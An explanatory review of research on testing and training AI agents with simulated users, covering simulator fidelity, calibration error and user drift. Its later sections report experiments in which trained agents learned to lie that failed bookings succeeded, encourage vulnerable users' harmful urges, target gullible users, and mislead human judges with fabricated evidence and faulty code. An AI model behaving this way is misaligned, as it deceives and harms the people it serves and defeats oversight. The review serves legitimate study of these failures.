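In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned user model UserLM scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, lower than a role-played GPT-4o at 71.2. But Suh and colleagues trained the better agent with a simulator built in much the same way as UserLM, on data from the same source.

The most likely explanation is that UserLM handles τ-bench's detailed instructions poorly. Zhou and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often with specialised user models than with people, which they attribute to the models' difficulty following complex instructions. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator would struggle with τ-bench for the same reason. Their trial used open-ended writing, which is much closer to the conversations in WildChat than τ-bench is.

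The two simulators are also different models. UserLM has eight billion parameters and the one in the human trial had 14 billion, but size probably matters little here, because an agent trained against the seven-billion-parameter version of the trial simulator was almost as good.

The index also measures things that may not affect training. For example, it includes a simulator's ratings of the agent, whereas Suh and colleagues left the rating to separate judges. UserLM fell furthest behind GPT-4o on how it shared information, scoring 50.8 against 84.4, partly because it put so many identifying details, such as order numbers and postcodes, into each message. Those details rarely come up in tasks like writing a blog post. UserLM's reactions to errors were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were, scoring 80.0 against 72.4.

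Suh and colleagues examined whether nine measures of a simulator's similarity to people were related to the quality of the agents trained with it. Simulators that matched people in the meaning of their messages, in message length and in when they ended a conversation tended to produce better agents. Similarity in average word length and capitalisation was not related to agent quality. The comparison included only a handful of simulators, too few to establish which measures are useful.

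The results don't contradict each other, because neither project trained an agent with UserLM on τ-bench tasks and then tested it with people. They suggest that a developer should measure the simulated user's fidelity on the task the agent will perform, and on behaviour that changes what the agent has to do.

### Other evidence from real people

Training with a role-played user can help. In *CollabLLM* (2025), an assistant trained this way gave real users a better experience than the original assistant did. Suh and colleagues used that project's role-playing prompt, judging criteria and human trial design, so those choices alone can't explain why their own agent failed to improve. The two projects used different starting models. *CollabLLM* also rewarded each reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation, whereas Suh and colleagues gave one score to the whole conversation.

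*FSPO* (2025) trained a model to personalise its answers using preferences that language models had generated for invented users, and real people preferred the resulting answers. The invented users supplied preferences but did not converse, so errors could not build up over several turns.

Evidence for learning from human behaviour also comes from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Suh and colleagues recount that researchers trained one agent with a partner that imitated recorded human players, and the agent worked well with real people. Agents that train only with one another can develop conventions that people cannot follow.

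Qian and colleagues also tested their agents with people, but the results are weak evidence about training. Five doctoral students in computer science played the user in two guessing games. In the game with the secret object, agents with four and eight billion parameters each solved 32 of 41 tasks with the students, compared with 25 and 23, respectively, with GPT-4o.

The students made the game easier than GPT-4o did. They were supposed to judge the agent's questions without revealing the answer, but they sometimes gave hints, such as that an event had happened in the past, "but not that far". GPT-4o usually answered only "yes", "no" or "maybe". The smaller agent solved 20 tasks with GPT-4o before training, 25 with GPT-4o after training, and 32 with the students after training. No untrained agent played with the students, so it is impossible to tell how much training helped with people. Most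 role-played users in the τ-bench study were easier to serve than people, but the students were easier than GPT-4o, so a developer can't assume that real users will always be harder.

### Simulators made for training agents

*MIMESIS* describes a user simulator that developers at Meta designed as a training partner. They first trained it on the users' side of real conversations. They then taught it to write a private thought before each message, using a dataset in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies.

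In a further stage, the simulator was trained to show 13 awkward behaviours, such as hiding a requirement, changing the requirements gradually and not answering a clarifying question. It played customers in support scenarios with known facts. The reward was higher if the behaviour appeared at a natural point and fitted those facts. For example, a customer could withhold an order number only if the scenario gave her one. The reward was lower if the simulator described the behaviour instead of acting it out.

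The researchers then trained agents in the environments from *UserRL* and tested them with nine simulators not used in training. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.1, and those trained with the new simulator averaged 29.5. The latter scored higher with all nine test simulators, by between 1.5 and about 4.5 points.

The simulator's private thoughts allowed a further improvement. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the thought and the next message and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent then reads the note and estimates how probable each word of the original reply would have been. The extra training gives each word a weight of

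weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log p(word with the note) − log p(word without it))))

If β is 1, a word that the note makes twice as probable gets a weight of 2/3, and a word it makes half as probable gets 1/3, so the agent learns more from words the note makes more probable. In use, the agent is given neither the notes nor the thoughts. Coaching raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1, with gains for all nine test users.

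These results are good evidence that the agents didn't just learn the habits of one simulator. But the paper's main results don't include a trial of the trained agents with people, so evidence about real users is still missing. The simulator also makes up the private thoughts, so any mistake in them about what users want would carry over into the coaching.

The paper's comparison with real users may also overstate how much easier simulated users are. It reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench and with 82% to 84% of users played by leading general-purpose models. But Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% for an agent running on GPT-5.2. If the human figure came from that older agent, part of the gap reflects a better agent.

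### Safeguards before release

The online shop can reduce the risk by training its agent with several kinds of simulated customer. A role-played customer can handle precise order details, and a model fine-tuned on the shop's chat records can write the vague or abrupt messages that real people send. Giving one role-playing model several personas is unlikely to be enough, because personas added little in the experiment by Suh and colleagues.

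Developers should keep at least one simulator out of training, preferably one with a different underlying model and different conversations. If the agent's score rises with the training simulators but falls with the held-out one, the agent has probably begun to exploit the training simulators' mistakes. Developers also need a simulator separate from the final test simulator for adjusting settings and deciding when to stop training, because each such decision fits the agent to the simulator used to make it.

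The test should use different judges from the training, because changing only the simulator won't show whether the agent has learned to tailor its replies to the training judges. Suh and colleagues changed judges for WildBench, where the agent trained with plain role-play improved only slightly. Different language models may still share a bias toward long replies, so people should label a random sample of the test conversations.

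Customers with real problems should try the agent before release. Zhou and colleagues point out that agreement among several simulators can't replace a check with people when the claim is about real users. The shop should randomly assign customers to the new agent or the current one, because a test without the current agent would have the same gap as the *UserRL* trial. If customers instead compare the two agents side by side, about 300 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%. Five choices by one customer in the same conversation provide less information than five by different customers, so the shop should recruit more customers rather than ask each one for more choices.

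## Testing an agent with simulated users

Before deciding whether to release its agent, the online shop wants to know how the agent will deal with customers. To test it, the shop has to supply the customer's side of the conversation. It could send a fixed script, replay the start of a recorded conversation, run a user simulator or recruit people.

| User's side | After the agent replies | Comparison it supports | What it leaves out |
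|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The next message arrives whatever the agent wrote | Two agents' answers to the same message | Anything that depends on the agent's questions |
| Replayed human opening | The user stays silent, and a judge assesses what the agent did | Two agents' next steps from the same real situation | Whether the user got what she wanted in the end |
| User simulator | A program responds | Two agents over whole conversations, if the simulator's errors don't favour one of them | How real users would have responded |
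| Live people | A person responds | Success and satisfaction among people like the participants | An exact repeat with the same user |

Live people give the most direct evidence, but they also adapt to the agent, so two agents may not face equally hard requests.

### Replaying how real interactions began

In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) tested agents that moved around a simulated house and followed a person's instructions. Each agent took part in about 2,200 live five-minute sessions. People tended to give easier instructions to less capable agents, which made the scores hard to interpret.

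The team's alternative, the Standardised Test Suite, used recordings of two people playing together. The researchers chose 160 scenarios, ten for each of 16 kinds of behaviour. In one, a player asks the other to touch a particular candle with a pillow. The software replayed the recording up to a chosen moment, making the agent's character do what the human player had done, and then handed control to the agent. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, and people marked each of its 1,600 clips as a success or a failure.

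This method took less than a sixth as much human time as live testing. Its ranking of agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from live sessions. The correlation was 0.64 for scripted tasks with automatic scoring and 0.46 for a measure of how well agents predicted recorded human actions. The reported significance levels imply that these correlations are based on only about 20 agents, so the advantage over scripted tasks is uncertain.

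A later DeepMind project gives another reason to distrust scripts. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested agents on 162 scenarios taken from sessions in which people had tried to challenge an agent. Agents trained on six scripted tasks with scripted rewards did poorly, presumably because real requests were much more varied.

Replay is seriously limited for conversations because the person who gave the instruction does nothing after the agent takes over, so an agent that asks "Which candle?" gets no answer. The shop could replay the kettle customer's first two messages and have people judge the next reply, but it couldn't find out whether she would have received a kettle by Saturday. The recording also contains the old agent's replies, so the new agent has to continue from a situation it might never have created. The Interactive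 Agents Team suggested letting a trained agent play the missing person, which would turn the replay into a user simulation.

### The score depends on which model plays the user

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test result depends on the simulator. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and changed only the model playing the customer.

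| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The same agent scored almost nine points higher when Sonnet 4.5 played the customer than when Sonnet 3.7 did. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although it is the largest of six possible gaps. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer. It may also have seen the tasks in its training data, since they became public in 2024. Either way, a developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent.

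The range can be much wider when the simulated user has more to do. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that watch a simulated user cook and advise her on the next step. The user does all the cooking, so an incompetent simulator can ruin a dish despite good advice. To succeed in time, she must serve the right dish within roughly twice the time an error-free run takes. They kept Gemini 3.7 Flash as the assistant and ran the same 90 episodes with four models as the user.

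| Model playing the user | Success in time | Success at any time | User's words per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% | 229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% | 424 |

With Qwen3.8-27B as the user, only two of the 90 episodes succeeded in time. Zheng and colleagues suspect that smaller models often fail to follow the complex instructions that make the simulated user behave as intended. If so, the 2.2% success rate mainly measures how poorly the simulator followed its instructions. The other three models had between 19 and 26 successes, and the differences among them could be due to chance.

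Averaging over several simulators would not solve this problem, because one incompetent simulator would lower the average. The shop should check each simulator against people and drop any that can't do the user's part.

The simulator's timing also matters, because it can change which assistant scores best. In most chat simulations, the user waits for as long as the agent needs. Zheng and colleagues compared a short fixed delay with each assistant's real response time, during which the simulated user carried on cooking. Gemini 4 Argon's success rate fell from 60.9% with the fixed delay to 33.1% with its real response time, because some warnings arrived after the mistake. Muse Glimmer rose from 40.7% to 42.7% and took the lead.

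### What happened when people attempted the same tasks

Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with real people. To get a range of difficulty, they first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then grouped the tasks by number of successful runs, from zero to five, and took three from each group, 18 in total.

They then recruited participants in four countries. In the United States, they chose White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and divided both into three age bands. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, all participants were aged 18 to 34. Each of the nine groups had about 40 people, except the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English, of whom the researchers found only 22. Every participant attempted four tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. The researchers had removed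 names and personality cues from the instructions so that these wouldn't influence how people behaved.

They measured the mismatch with what this report calls outcome calibration error:

error = w₁·|h₁ − s₁| + w₂·|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆·|h₆ − s₆|

Here h is the agent's success rate with people in a group of tasks, s is its success rate with simulated users in that group, and w is the group's share of the human conversations. Suppose the agent succeeds with 20% of simulated users and 40% of people in one group, and with 80% of simulated users and 60% of people in a second, equally weighted group. The average success rate is 50% for both simulated users and people, but the outcome calibration error is 20 points.

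In the study, the simulated success rates were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, so they averaged 50% by construction. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. Comparing only the averages gives an error of about five points, but the outcome calibration error was 15.1.

The largest gaps between simulated and human success rates were on tasks with simulated success rates of 0% and 60%. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks that had never succeeded in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks that had succeeded three times out of five.

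The published figures also show that errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. If the six groups had equal weight, the absolute gaps add up to about 91 points (6 × 15.1) and the signed gaps to about −29 (6 × −4.8). This means people did better by a total of about 31 points in some groups and worse by about 60 in others. The hardest group accounts for all 31, so simulated customers made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and, overall, better on the rest.

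Conversations with people and with simulated customers had about the same number of turns but failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures and the customer alone for 40%. With people, those figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and see too little of what happens when customers misunderstand or leave something out.

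These participants were also playing assigned roles. Real customers know what they want without reading instructions, so they might have made fewer mistakes and done better than 45.2%.

### How much of the gap chance could explain

Five runs are too few to measure how hard a task is. A task that succeeds in 20% of simulated conversations on average will fail all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and be placed in the 0% group. The simulated success rates in the comparison also appear to come from these same five runs, which would explain why they average exactly 50%. The hardest group has a simulated rate of 0% because the researchers selected tasks that failed all five runs, and new runs of those tasks would probably produce some successes.

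To estimate how many, suppose that tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task that succeeded k times in five runs then has an expected true rate of

(k + 1) / 7

New simulated runs would give average rates of about 14%, 29%, 43%, 57%, 71% and 86% in the six groups. Chance would then explain about 14 of the 31 points in the hardest group and about 14 points of any apparent overestimate in the easiest group. In the 60% group, it would explain only 3 of the 21 points. The remaining 18 points are better evidence of a real difference, but the group has only three tasks, and chance differences in which tasks it includes could easily shift its true rate by 10 points.

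If people had behaved exactly like the simulated customers, the six gaps would be about 14, 9, 3, 3, 9 and 14 points, and the outcome calibration error would be about 9. Having only three tasks in each group would raise the expected error to about 11. A perfect simulator would therefore have scored about 11 in this study, while the actual simulator scored 15.1.

These figures depend on how the true rates are spread. A spread with more easy tasks, matching the 68% average on the full benchmark, gives similar results. If the agent can never complete some tasks, fewer of the successes in the hardest group are due to chance.

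One of Seshadri and colleagues' own checks fits this explanation. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again, 11 moved to a different group. They concluded that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But if the true rates are evenly spread, about 11 of the 18 tasks should also move when the five runs are repeated with the same prompt.

Researchers could fix the problem by using the first five runs to select and group the tasks, then measuring the simulated success rates on a new set of runs. Five more runs of each of the 18 tasks would add only 90 simulated conversations.

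Zhou, Sun and colleagues used all 165 τ-bench tasks and a newer agent, and found that most simulators overstated the agent's success. Their result is compatible with the five-point gap on the balanced set of tasks. Balancing fixes the simulated average at 50%, so that gap can't be used to estimate the overstatement on the whole benchmark. GPT-4o customers produced a 67.8% success rate on all 115 retail tasks, so easy tasks must be more common in the full retail set than in the balanced one. If simulated customers overstate success on easy tasks, the gap on the full benchmark is probably larger than five points.

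### One simulator for different groups of people

The study's evidence about dialect is stronger, because it compares people with people.

| Participants | Success with people | Outcome calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
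| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent's success rate was 11 percentage points lower with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The grouping problem can't explain this, because both groups attempted the same tasks. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

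The study can't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because the researchers selected participants by race and dialect together. Message length and conversation length were similar in the two groups. The agent chose the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong product, in 39% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25% of conversations with the other group.

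All these participants were compared with the same simulated success rates. For speakers of Standard American English, the outcome calibration error was 11.7, close to the 11 that a perfect simulator might have scored. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it was 20.3, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A shop that tested only with this simulator would expect 50% success on these tasks for everyone and would miss that one group was getting worse service.

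Describing a customer's background in the prompt does not reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical name and a city from each country, the outcome calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. The researchers regrouped the tasks each time, so chance may account for part of these changes too.

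### Which part of a test a human study checks

A human study may check how a test is scored without checking the simulated user.

Zheng and colleagues had 45 people cook in their simulator, each with three unnamed assistants. Participants ranked the assistants after each of three rounds. Two language models scored the assistants' messages on qualities such as factual accuracy and usefulness. When a participant preferred one assistant to another, the preferred one also had the higher score 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

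That is good support for the scoring method. But the scores came from the participants' own sessions, so the result doesn't show that simulated users would have led to the same preferences. To show that, the researchers would have had to score the same assistants in simulated sessions and compare those scores with people's rankings.

The simulated users behaved differently from people, which gives some reason for doubt. While cooking, people sent 0.39 messages per 100 time steps, whereas simulated users sent 16.1 (11.7 if time is counted the same way for both). People answered 2% of the assistant's messages within ten time steps, and simulated users answered 79%. Simulated users also announced their next action in 24% of their messages, compared with 1% for people. An assistant in the simulation is therefore often told what the user is about to do, and may be able to prevent mistakes that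 it would miss with a person who rarely speaks.

The simulator also exaggerated differences in skill. Simulated novices completed 25% of tasks and simulated experts completed all of them, whereas people completed 50% in their first session without an assistant and 79% in their last. But simulated users changed their behaviour much as people did when they trusted AI less or wanted fewer interruptions. For example, simulated users who disliked interruptions asked for guidance less often, by almost the same amount as people did.

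### When a different agent produces a different customer

Suppose the shop tests two agents with identical simulated customers and finds that one agent satisfies more of them. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this test only resembles a randomised experiment, because a simulated person's unstated traits don't exist until the model has to write something that depends on them. In a randomised experiment, the participants in each condition are alike on average before the experiment begins.

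In their example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man in separate conversations with two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To keep each conversation coherent, the model may write like a serious athlete with the technical coach and like someone less active with the other. If the man is more satisfied with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may be simulating someone easier to please. The researchers call this change in the simulated user "user drift".

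The result of the simulated test can be written as

P(satisfied | agent) = Σ P(trait | agent) · P(satisfied | trait, agent)

where the sum runs over the possible unstated traits. In a real experiment, random assignment makes the first factor the same for both agents. With a simulated user, it can change with the agent.

Suppose each of the two coaches satisfies 50% of athletes and 80% of less active people. If half of real users are athletes, both coaches satisfy 65%. Now suppose the simulated user becomes an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 20% of the time with the other. The technical coach satisfies 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%, and the other coach satisfies 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%. The test shows an 18-point advantage for the other coach, even though the two are equally good.

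Lin and colleagues look for drift by asking the simulated user about something the agent could not have changed. Statisticians call this a negative control outcome. In one experiment, an assistant either praised or criticized a book. The researchers then asked the simulated user about its race and citizenship, and whether it had already heard of the book. They put each question to a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence another. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the simulated people differ too.

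The size of the difference is the total variation distance between the two sets of answers, which for a yes-or-no question is the gap between the percentages answering yes. Even without drift, chance would produce an average gap of about 10 points with 30 conversations in each condition and a question that half of users would answer yes to. Averaging over many simulated users does not remove this gap, because the distance can't be negative.

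Lin and colleagues tested six models on the book task, a similar film task and an opinion survey with a leading statement before each question. The answers usually differed noticeably between conditions. Two models showed very little drift on the film task, but the researchers expected these two, the smallest and oldest, to be the worst at inferring a person from context. Little drift therefore doesn't necessarily mean a model is a good simulator.

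Some of the survey's control questions are open to objection because they are also political, and a leading statement might change how real people answer them too. Race and citizenship are safer controls, but they may not reveal drift in the traits that affect the result. In the book task, some models' demographic answers hardly changed, while their answers about having heard of the book changed with the condition.

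To reduce drift, the researchers fix more of the user's traits before the conversation starts. They ask each simulated user about a trait in both conditions, pick one of the answers at random, and add it to that user's description in both conditions. They then rerun the test and repeat with more traits until the control answers are similar enough.

Adding traits such as region, income, education and marital status sometimes increased the drift at first, while adding questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it. In the survey, drift fell for most models as the researchers added traits, but in the conversations it hardly changed for some, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. The measured effect of the condition usually settled after several rounds. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a settled estimate can still be wrong. Only a matching experiment with people could show whether it is right.

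A good control question for the shop would be when the customer needs her kettle. If simulated customers say there is no hurry more often with the new agent than with the old one, they are easier to satisfy, which may explain the new agent's higher score. The shop can write the deadline into the simulator's note. The detailed instructions in τ-bench probably leave less room for drift than a one-line persona, but they still leave out traits such as patience. Each added detail also narrows the range of customers in the test, so the shop should specify the facts that affect the outcome for each customer and vary them across customers.

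### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a test with simulated users only if the report shows what differed between the agents and what stayed the same.

| What to state | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| The claim | The new agent resolves more returns than the current one. The shop makes no forecast of the success rate with customers. |
| The user's side | The model and version, its full instructions, and what the simulated customer knew. Both agents faced the same simulator. |
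| Timing and endings | The customer waits for each reply and leaves after 15 messages at most. |
| Tasks and runs | 100 returns drawn at random from last year's records, with five runs each. None of these runs helped to select the tasks. |
| Other simulators | The result with each of three simulators, listed separately. |
| Control questions | How often customers said they were in a hurry, for each agent. |
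| Human check | How many people took part, who they were, and the success rate for each group of people and each type of task. |
| Failures | How many the agent caused, how many the customer caused, and how many came from a customer who didn't follow the instructions. |

The shop should report the success rates from the human check with the outcome calibration error and an estimate of the error a perfect simulator would get on the same design. It can estimate this by splitting its participants at random into two halves and comparing them, using the same tasks and number of conversations. If the halves differ by 8 points on this measure, an error of 10 for the simulator is a good result. The shop can also use the human results to correct the simulated average.

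The report should list the number of tasks separately, because more runs can't make up for too few tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. An average over 18 randomly chosen tasks then has a standard error of about 7 points, however many times the shop repeats each one. With 115 tasks, the standard error falls to about 3 points. When the shop compares two agents, it should give both the same tasks and calculate the difference on each one, so that a task that is hard for both doesn't count against either.

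## Alignment experiments in which models stand in for people

Alignment researchers study whether an AI system does what people want, and some of the failures they look for are too harmful to risk with real people. For example, it would be unethical to let a partly trained chatbot advise real addicts to see whether it encourages them to relapse. Researchers instead have a model play the addict, and then have to decide what the result implies about people.

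### Four claims a simulated experiment may support

Suppose the online shop trains its agent on thumbs-up ratings from simulated customers. These customers rate good news highly, so the agent learns to say that it has booked a courier even when the booking has failed. The shop could draw several conclusions from this, and each requires something different from the simulator.

| Claim | Example | What the simulator must get right |
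|---|---|---|
| Possibility: the failure can happen | Training on ratings can produce an agent that lies about bookings | Some real customers would rate the lie as the simulated ones did |
| Mechanism: a particular cause produces it | The agent lies because customers can't see the booking system | Simulated customers respond to that cause as people do |
| Prevalence: it is common among real users | The agent lies to 3% of customers | Each kind of customer appears as often as in reality and reacts realistically |
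| Safety: the system won't fail | The agent never lies about bookings | Every kind of customer who might bring out the lie appears, and the agent can't tell the test from real use |

One believable example is enough to show that a behavior is possible. To test what causes it, researchers change the suspected cause, for instance by letting customers see the booking system, and check whether the lying stops. Simulation suits this well because researchers can keep everything else the same. Estimating how common the behavior is requires realistic proportions, which simulated users often don't match.

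A safety claim is the hardest to support because it covers cases that nobody has tested. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of simulated conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n conversations without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n, so 3,000 such conversations put it below 0.1%. This bound applies only to simulated customers. Suppose the agent lies only to very trusting customers, who make up 2% of the real ones. If the simulator played them in that proportion, a test of 150 conversations would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, but if it never played them, even a million conversations would not reveal the lie.

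A failure found with simulated customers is informative about people only if some real customers would reward the same behavior. Otherwise, the experiment shows only that training exploits bad ratings, which experiments with gold reward models had already established.

### An agent trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, to please simulated users in four settings.

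| Setting | What the user brings | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | A request for a booking that will fail because of a software error | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | Doubt about whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
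| Political-questions | A question that gives away the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The same Llama model also played the user, except in action-advice, where it was too unrealistic, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini. The user model rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a reply with a 50% chance of an 8 and a 50% chance of a 9 scored 8.5. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the agent on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, and repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated agent.

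Before this training, the agent behaved well except in some action-advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it to buy lottery tickets. The trained agent praised the plan and advised her how to avoid being noticed. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

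### How 2% of users can be enough

In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many real people would prefer honest advice. They therefore divided the users into "gameable" ones, whom the agent could influence by harmful means to give good ratings, and others whom it could not. The agent also received a short profile of each user. The profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

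Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice.

A simple calculation explains why such a small group can matter. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, g the rating points a harmful reply gains with a gameable user, and l the points it loses with anyone else. A harmful reply raises the expected rating if

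q · g > (1 − q) · l

If the agent can't tell users apart and q is 0.02, the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If a user's profile raises q to 0.9, the gain only has to exceed a ninth of the loss. With a reliable cue, the group's share of the population hardly affects which behavior earns the most reward with its members, although the agent still needs to encounter enough of them in training to learn that behavior.

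The agent can learn to target gameable users from a cue that doesn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only cue was their favourite colour, and the agent learned to target those who liked red. In another version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the agent had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

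### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, including comparisons from the Bai project. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up three quarters of the examples. It did improve the agent's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the agent safer than it was. The tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of therapy-talk users were gameable, the trained agent scored no differently from the original model.

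The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The agent instead learned to discourage the user from booking, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception. In therapy-talk, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the agent learned from the remaining borderline ones to encourage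 harmful behaviour.

Reading the agent's reasoning gave little protection against harmful advice. When the researchers let an agent trained for therapy talk write private notes before replying, it almost always used them to justify harmful advice as good for the user.

### The premise that the simulator supplies

The argument from these results to a risk for real people has five premises:

1. Training makes an agent more likely to give the kinds of reply that earned good feedback.
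2. Some real users give better feedback to a harmful reply than to a harmless one.
3. Something in the conversation or profile distinguishes those users from the rest.
4. The agent produces harmful replies often enough during training for the feedback to reinforce them.
5. The developer's safeguards don't remove the advantage of those replies.

If all five hold, training on user feedback can produce an agent that harms a few users and treats the others well.

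The training run was real, so it is direct evidence of how a model responds to this feedback, how easily it finds harmful replies and how well two safeguards work. It does not test the premise about real users' feedback, which the researchers built into the simulator through their prompts. They also supplied the cues, which are probably neater than those in real conversations, although the favourite-colours experiment shows that a cue only needs to correlate with the feedback.

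Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority. They expect such a minority to exist because users often like replies that confirm their views, may rate a conversation before its harm becomes apparent, and can't see everything the agent does. A few may also deliberately reward bad behaviour. The researchers add that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does.

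This defence is strongest for booking-assistance. The kettle customer can't see the shop's booking system, so she has good reason to prefer a cheerful confirmation to an error message until Saturday, when she finds there is no kettle. The defence is weakest for action-advice, where simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues themselves call that set-up unrealistic. For therapy-talk, the premise is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The researchers also chose the 2% as a setting, so it doesn't estimate how many real people are vulnerable.

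Real users rate only some conversations. The researchers couldn't get their user model to do this realistically, so they scored every conversation and kept those with the highest and lowest scores. If vulnerable people rate conversations less often than others do, they will influence training less than they did in the simulation.

### When real people judged the trained agent

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained agents on rewards that imitated human judgement and then measured how often people accepted the agents' mistakes. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, with the help of the agent's argument for one of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.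 To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues included only questions that the agent got wrong both before and after training when they calculated the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

| Task | Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Learned from human evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Learned from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
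| Programming | Whether the program passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained agents' outputs more often overall, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained agents made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read.

Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward to simulate a person checking code. In a pilot study, the students had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the reward did something similar. It had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' judgements, compared with 0.63 between one student and another. The agent trained on this reward produced faulty programs that passed the tests real students wrote, so the weakness it had learned to exploit in the simulator also existed in people.

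Wen and colleagues also trained agents on correctness itself. These agents' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward made the other agents' errors more misleading.

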